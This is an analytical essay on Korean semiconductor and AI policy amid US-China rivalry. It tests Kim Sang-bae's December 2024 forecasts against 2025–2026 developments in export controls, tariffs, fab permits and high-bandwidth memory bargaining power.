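Kim gave his lecture on 3 December 2024, four weeks after Donald Trump won a second term. He expected a harder American line against China, more attention to supply chain security, and possibly a tariff war. The Biden administration had described its aim as "de-risking", or reducing dangerous dependence on China without ending trade. Kim asked whether policy would now return to "decoupling", or separation, and whether the emphasis would move from economic to military security.

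Biden's officials had spoken of a small yard with a high fence, meaning strict export controls on a few technologies. Kim predicted a "larger yard, higher fence", with stricter controls on more technologies. He also expected loose regulation of American technology companies at home, and thought the export controls might extend to AI, including large language models.

Kim described Trump's approach to alliances as transactional and said Korea would have to bargain over things it had regarded as part of the alliance. He listed tariffs, subsidies, the cost of stationing American troops and Washington's dealings with North Korea as dangers, and shipbuilding and cooperation in cyberspace and outer space as opportunities. He put many of these points as questions and gave no probabilities or dates.

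Kim described two effects that favour the United States. One is an "effect of openness", in which it leads because others build on its technology, and the other is an "effect of blockade", in which it denies that technology to a rival. Blockade also has the adverse effect of pushing China to build its own ecosystem. Kim thought China was still weak in original technology despite its large output of research and patents, and he left open whether quantity would turn into quality. But China could also compete through its size and its politics.

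The adverse effect is particularly serious for Korea because a self-sufficient China would stop buying Korean memory. The growth of Chinese DRAM capacity suggests that this had already begun. Korea could then lose much of the Chinese market even if it never fully sided with Washington, which weakens the commercial case for staying neutral. But Korean support for stricter controls could speed up the loss by giving Chinese customers another reason to switch suppliers.

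Kim mentioned Chip 4 and Micron as possible successors to the Huawei affair and asked what Korea should do if such a challenge came again. His answer was three tasks for Korean diplomacy, which he applied to AI:

- Brokerage means finding a place between competing camps. His example is Korean AI companies working between developers of closed models, such as Google and OpenAI, and developers of open ones, such as Meta and Alibaba.
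- Coalition diplomacy means gathering partners among advanced and developing countries, including those that want AI in their own languages and under their own control.
- Norm diplomacy means proposing rules that Western and non-Western countries could both accept, and hosting the conferences where they discuss them.

One can translate these tasks into chip policy, though Kim does not. The second task is probably the most useful. The Netherlands, Japan and Taiwan also have companies that are important to the supply chain and lose Chinese sales when Washington tightens its rules. Korea and these countries could jointly ask for longer notice or for permission to maintain existing plants. Brokerage looks harder, because a Korean chipmaker that needs an American permit has little room to mediate between Washington and a Chinese customer.

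### Advice to the state and advice to firms

Kim directs almost all his recommendations at the state. He wants a digital "statecraft" that combines diplomacy with technical capacity, including Korean-language AI and national platforms, and he warns that self-reliance will not be enough because AI is a "game of scale". He treats chips mainly as one of Korea's assets, and does not tell Samsung or SK hynix whether to upgrade their Chinese plants, accept American subsidies or take Micron's customers. The timing was also bad for advice to the state, because President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law on the day of the lecture and the National Assembly impeached him less than two weeks later.

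Others have been more specific. Lee mostly describes what Korea was already doing, which he sums up as diversifying suppliers, seeking "technological sovereignty", reforming government and supporting advanced industries. Some evidence suggests this works for materials. Korea's reliance on Japan for hydrogen fluoride fell from 41.9 percent in 2018 to 7.7 percent in 2022, although its reliance for photoresist, the light-sensitive coating, fell only from 93.2 to 77.4 percent. But Korea depends heavily on foreign machines. It relies on ASML, and it bought 84 percent of its ion implanters, which alter the electrical properties of silicon, from the United States.

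Koo recommends that Korea move further away from China as both a market and a supplier. He also wants better relations with Japan, because he thinks Korea cannot benefit fully from an American-led supply chain while it quarrels with another member. KIEP suggests steps that a company could take, namely joint design work with American chip firms and a focus on high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory used in AI processors. It recommends starting in the United States with small test lines and research centres and expanding them only if demand justifies it.

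ITIF, a Washington think tank, makes the most direct case for siding with the United States. It argues that China will push out Korean memory chips once its own producers mature, as it did with foreign solar panels and telecommunications equipment. It therefore recommends that Korea align its export controls with American ones and ban transfers of technology with military uses, while continuing to sell other chips to China. In return, Korea would seek a "chips-for-trade" arrangement that limits American tariffs on its main exports. The argument about Chinese substitution is persuasive, but the bargain depends on Washington honoring it, and Kim's prediction of a transactional alliance gives reason to doubt that it would.

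Lee Woo-geun, a professor at Tsinghua University in Beijing, wants Korea to keep so large a lead in advanced chips that rivals could hardly close it, and to cooperate with China on general-purpose chips, according to Asia Business Daily's *Korea Should Seek Cooperation with China through a 'Half-Gap' Strategy*.

### Can skating guide a decision?

An obvious objection to the skating strategy is that it does not tell anyone what to do. In the Micron case, ITIF's advice would favour holding back, and Lee Woo-geun's would favour selling ordinary memory. *KIMS Periscope* No. 289, an essay from the Korea Institute for Maritime Strategy, recommends that the government support the United States openly but indirectly, and join other allies in a harder policy if China retaliates anyway. Skating is compatible with all these choices. In hindsight, one could describe almost any Korean policy as skating,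 including the vice minister's decision to leave the matter to the companies.

The best defense of Kim's advice is that it offers a posture, and a fixed rule would be worse because the two governments keep changing the conditions. Filling Micron's orders was riskier in May 2023, when the Korean plants had a temporary exemption, than it would have been after October, when they had a standing permission. A government committed to one answer could not have taken advantage of that change. Kim's posture also rules out two real options, which are relying on the United States for security and China for trade, as Korea used to do, and permanently choosing one bloc.

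This reply is reasonable for diplomats, but Kim gives them no signal for when to move. It works less well for chipmakers, because a chip factory takes years to build and cannot follow a ministry that can change its position in a week. Korean companies could adjust mainly through new investment, and Koo cites a figure showing that by 2023 Korean firms across all industries were investing nearly 15 times as much in the United States as in China. That steady move towards one side looks more like ITIF's advice than like skating.

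## Korean chipmakers in 2025 and 2026: a test of the analysis

Searches of the Korean press found no statement by Kim on chips after his December 2024 lecture, though he may have written about them since in journals or for his research centre. The judgements below on 2025 and 2026 are therefore not his. His expectations are still fairly easy to test, because Trump took office seven weeks after the lecture and soon had to decide most of the issues Kim had listed.

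### Permission to run a factory in China

If, as Kim argues, states exploit one-sided dependence on a supplier, the United States can also use its permits for Korean factories in China to put pressure on Korea. These permits have proved insecure. Samsung and SK hynix first received a one-year exemption in October 2022, then validated end-user status, which had no expiry date, in October 2023. In late August 2025 the US Commerce Department announced that it would withdraw this status at the end of the year. It said it would license what the existing plants needed to keep running, but not equipment to expand them or upgrade their technology. Shortly before the deadline it approved the two companies' equipment shipments for 2026, so they now depend on annual approval from Washington.

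The "standing" permission had lasted little more than two years, a short time compared with the life of a chip factory. As Triolo points out, the companies cannot recover most of their investment in China by leaving.

In November 2026 the new limits conflicted with another American aim. James Jungbok Lee (2026), in *US chip strategy can't succeed without South Korea*, describes a Reuters report that SK hynix was considering a $45 billion investment in New York. To pay for part of it, the company wanted to produce more NAND flash at its Dalian plant, which required importing American machines. The Commerce Department was reluctant to allow the imports because the machines could raise the plant's capacity or improve its technology. The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, promptly urged Korean chipmakers to resist American pressure. Lee notes that Beijing has an interest in dividing the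 allies but thinks the criticism raises a fair question about whether Washington has considered Korean commercial interests.

It is less clear that Washington was using the permit as leverage over Korea. A $45 billion factory would have been a large concession, yet officials still hesitated. Their reported objection was the one the department had announced in August 2025, before this dispute began. They may have been holding out for more, but a simpler explanation is that the controls were aimed at China and also affected a Korean company. Kim's idea of geopolitical feedback is less useful for explaining cases where a policy directed at another country harms an ally, which are probably more common for Korea.

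### AI chips for China

Kim's forecast of a "larger yard, higher fence" did badly on AI processors, the product that mattered most. The administration did begin by tightening the rules. In April 2025 it required a licence for the H20, a weaker processor that Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market. Then it changed course. Lee Jae-won (2026), in *미국발 AI 경쟁의 새로운 국면* ("A New Phase in the AI Competition"), an analysis for the Korean foreign ministry's economic security centre, sets out the later steps:

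- In May 2025 the administration repealed a Biden rule that capped how many AI chips each country could buy.
- In August 2025 it let Nvidia sell the H20 to China in return for 15 percent of the revenue.
- In December 2025 Trump announced that China could also buy the H200, a much more powerful chip, and the government made this official on 15 January 2026.

Teer (2025), in *Tech War 2.0*, attributes the change to Chinese pressure. China sharply cut exports of critical minerals to most countries during 2025, and Washington moved from treating its security controls as non-negotiable towards bargaining with Beijing. If Teer is right, Kim's idea of geopolitical feedback was sound, but he drew the wrong forecast from it. In the lecture, Kim mentioned Korea's shortage of urea solution, a diesel additive it bought mainly from China, and the earlier American worry about Japanese chips, but his slides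 do not cover American dependence on Chinese minerals.

Minerals are probably only part of the explanation. The May 2025 repeal mostly affected countries other than China. American officials also argued that selling older chips would keep Chinese developers reliant on American technology, which is close to what Kim calls the effect of openness.

The forecast held up better for software. Kim Sang-bae had said that export controls might extend to large language models and asked what an "AI affair" comparable to the Huawei affair would mean for Korea. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department imposed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, then the newest models of the American company Anthropic. According to Kim Kyung-jin (2026), in *AI 주권, 흩어진 GPU로는 지킬 수 없다* ("Scattered GPUs Cannot Protect AI Sovereignty"), Korea's internet security agency and Korean chip and telecommunications companies,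 which had been using the models through Project Glasswing, lost access overnight. The department lifted the controls after 18 days, but Kim Kyung-jin concludes that a single American decision can cut off even an ally at any time.

American policy has not settled since. Park and Park (2026), in *'샌드위치' K반도체… "美中日과 협력하면서 실익 따져야* ("'Sandwiched' K-Chips"), report in Financial News that Trump and Xi Jinping met in September 2026 without any visible easing of the controls on advanced chips and chipmaking machines. They add that the two governments showed they could bargain over particular sectors while they continued to compete. On 1 December, Bae (2026), in *중국도 손 놓고 있지 않다…토종 AI 칩 자립 총력전* ("China Is Not Standing Idle Either"), wrote that American controls on chip exports to China had tightened again. Kim had asked whether "de-risking" would give way to "decoupling", but neither term describes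 the American government's practice of taking a share of the revenue from processors it had recently restricted.

### Tariffs and investment

Kim's forecast that Trump would treat the alliance as a transaction held up best. In August 2025 Trump threatened a 100 percent tariff on imported chips, with an exemption for companies that built factories in the United States. In November the two governments published an agreement under which Korea would invest 350 billion dollars in the United States, including 150 billion for shipbuilding, which Kim had listed among the opportunities for Korea. Washington lowered its tariffs on Korean cars and promised that the terms of any tariff on Korean chips would be no worse than those it gave to a trading partner with a chip trade at least as large as Korea's, which in practice meant Taiwan.

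Kim Sang-bae had listed tariffs as a danger, and so far the threat of them has had more effect than the tariffs themselves. In *Interview with Chris Miller* (Yoojin Kim, 2026), Miller, the historian who wrote *Chip War*, said that the Trump administration had not carried out most of its tariff threats against chips and did not want to make AI data centres more expensive to build. He also pointed out that earlier administrations had wanted more chip factories in the United States. Trump therefore kept an existing aim but changed the method of pursuing it.

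It is hard to say how much Korean investment the threats produced. SK hynix broke ground in August 2026 on a plant in Indiana that will package AI memory and cost more than four billion dollars. But the company had announced the plant in April 2024, under Biden, so Trump's tariffs cannot explain it.

Korean companies may also be helping to build a US industry that will need them less. Micron plans to invest more than $250 billion in the United States by 2035 and eventually to make 40 percent of its DRAM there. Baek Seo-in of Hanyang University told Financial News that Washington probably wants to rely less on Korea for DRAM.

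Park and Kim (2026), in *美 압박 속 中 따라붙어… K반도체 정부·기업 '원팀' 대응을* ("China Closes In amid US Pressure"), report two signs proposed by Choi Jeong-dong of the analysis firm TechInsights that investment abroad is becoming dangerous. One is that more than 25 to 30 percent of a company's advanced capacity is overseas, and the other is that it develops more than half of its next products with customers there. Kim Yong-seok of Gachon University suggests keeping the first stage of memory production, in which circuits are formed on wafers, in Korea and expanding packaging in the United States. Unlike Kim Sang-bae's skating strategy, proposals like these give a company something to measure.

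The tariffs also complicate Kim's theory of platform states. He expected members of each bloc to tie themselves more closely to their own side. Lee Jae-won worries that tariffs and competition between Korea and Taiwan to invest in the United States could instead weaken the technology alliance that Washington wants. If a platform owner charges its members more, it gives them a reason to keep an alternative.

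### Chinese memory and logic chips

Kim Sang-bae warned that a blockade would push China to build its own chip ecosystem. China's memory makers have since grown quickly. CXMT, which makes DRAM, and YMTC, which makes NAND flash, are both profitable again. The June 2026 Electronic Times column *메모리 강국을 넘어 설계 파트너로* ("From Memory Power to Design Partner") argues that high memory prices are giving Chinese companies large amounts of cash to spend on new capacity, research and domestic equipment. In July CXMT raised 8.6 billion dollars on the Shanghai exchange. It was the largest share offering by a chip company on the mainland market, according to Kim Kyung-jin, and institutional investors applied for 570 times the shares available to them.

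Observers disagree about how far CXMT can advance. Miller told Kim Hak-jae and Cho Eun-hyo (2026), in *韓, 초격차 유지해야 우위 굳힌다… 정부 R&D 뒷받침 필수* ("Korea Must Keep Its Commanding Lead"), that the company is already an important producer of ordinary DRAM. He does not expect it to win much of the high-bandwidth memory (HBM) market in the next few years, partly because it has no extreme ultraviolet machines and cannot get them. But The Korea Times' *What China's HBM catch-up should teach Korea* cites reports that CXMT is advancing in HBM faster than many people in Seoul expected. Choi expects China's capacity for the next generation of DRAM and HBM to expand seriously only after 2028 or 2029. None of these views implies that Korea is about to lose its lead, but under all of them its ordinary DRAM business is exposed to Chinese competition.

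China's position in logic chips is harder to judge. SMIC took 5.4 percent of world foundry revenue in the second quarter of 2026, close behind Samsung's 5.9 percent, while TSMC took 72.5 percent. Those shares include many older chips, so they are a poor measure of SMIC's most advanced processes. Huawei has presented a way around the lack of advanced lithography machines, a technique called LogicFolding that stacks circuits and shortens the distance data travels. The Electronic Times column cautions that Huawei still has to show it can mass-produce such chips with few enough defects.

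China's cool response when Washington allowed some H200 sales is better evidence for Kim. According to the column, China responded this way because it wants to develop suppliers such as Huawei, which imports would undercut. Some effects of a blockade may therefore persist after it is lifted.

China's chip effort began before the American controls, however. The state's main chip fund started in 2014, five years before the United States put Huawei on the Entity List, and its rounds total 686.7 billion yuan, twice the first two combined. CXMT's recent growth also owes a lot to a worldwide memory shortage unrelated to the blockade. The adverse effect Kim describes is probably real, but it is one of at least three causes of China's progress, along with state money and high memory prices.

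American policy is also more consistent towards these companies than on AI processors. The Defense Department lists CXMT and YMTC as "military companies", and Miller sees this as part of an attempt to limit their sales, funding and partnerships. The listing fits Kim's suggestion that the emphasis might move from economic to military security. Miller wants Korea to help by keeping components and materials for chipmaking machines out of China. Korean suppliers would be giving up sales now to protect Samsung and SK hynix later.

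### Does AI memory give Korea bargaining power?

Kim's lecture lists Korea's "competitive semiconductor industry" as a digital asset, after a Korean word processor, a search engine and social media services. Two years later that order looks odd, because AI processors need HBM, made of stacked DRAM chips, and Samsung and SK hynix are among its very few producers. Financial News' *The semiconductor cycle is now in the bottom of the third inning* (2026) reports an industry view that suppliers will meet only a little more than half of AI's demand for memory this year. An HBM chip takes about 135 days to make, so producers cannot respond quickly to a shortage.

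Several people have concluded that Korea now holds a chokepoint of its own. In January 2026 Miller predicted that Samsung and SK hynix would become "strategic gatekeepers", according to Financial News' *Memory Has Become a Core Weapon That Determines National Security* (2026). Sung-han Kim (2026), in *AI Moment for the U.S.-ROK Alliance*, calls Korea a pivotal country that can connect American innovation with manufacturing. Lee Jae-won urges the government to use Korea's indispensable position in HBM.

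The boom has also offset part of the loss of the Chinese market. China once took more than half of Korea's chip exports, but sales have spread to Taiwan, Vietnam and the United States, according to a Bank of Korea analysis in Financial News' *AI Reshapes the Semiconductor Export Map* (2026). Kim described Korea as squeezed between two markets and did not allow for a third source of demand this large. But some of this demand is American and passes through Taiwanese factories, so Korea may be replacing its dependence on China with dependence on the United States.

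This bargaining power has probably helped Korea against tariffs. If Washington held back because it did not want to make data centres more expensive, Korea benefited from American dependence without having to threaten anyone. The same bargaining power did not help SK hynix enough in the Dalian dispute, even though the company could offer both scarce memory and a large investment.

Korea has a real chokepoint in high-bandwidth memory (HBM), its best product, but few buyers to turn to besides American companies. American export controls cover HBM sales to China, so SK hynix cannot respond to pressure from Washington by selling to Chinese AI companies. Withholding supplies from American customers would be legal but reckless, because Korea needs American troops and the United States has its own chokepoint further up the supply chain, in the machines that Korean factories use.

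Another reason is that shortages end. Miller expects AI to keep demand for memory higher than in the past, but expects the usual cycles to continue. In the next downturn, the Chinese state could pay for CXMT to keep investing when Korean shareholders would want cuts. AMRO, which monitors East Asian economies, argues in *Tariffs, Tech Controls, and Techno-nationalism* (2026) that Korea's memory-dominated exports leave it very sensitive to the technology cycle, and that a shortage of chip designers makes it hard to diversify.

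Samsung and SK hynix are using the good years to expand. They plan to invest about 800 trillion won (580 billion dollars) in a new cluster in Korea's southwest to help double memory capacity in five years. Financial News' *Kim Yong-beom* (2026) quotes the president's policy chief calling production capacity "the new national power" and promising electricity, water and faster permits. This is close to Kim Sang-bae's platform state, but here the state mostly supplies infrastructure. The companies control the product that gives Korea its influence and have customers to keep, so the government needs their consent to use HBM as a bargaining tool.

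Korean advice has become more specific than the skating metaphor. *Korea must navigate US-China AI rivalry with strategic clarity* (Nam, 2026) reports on a roundtable where experts recommended working with both powers while setting clear limits around critical technologies and national security. Sung-han Kim, a former national security adviser, wanted Seoul to consult Washington about Korea's cooperation with China. For the chipmakers, the most useful subject for such talks may be a permit for their Chinese plants that lasts longer than a year.
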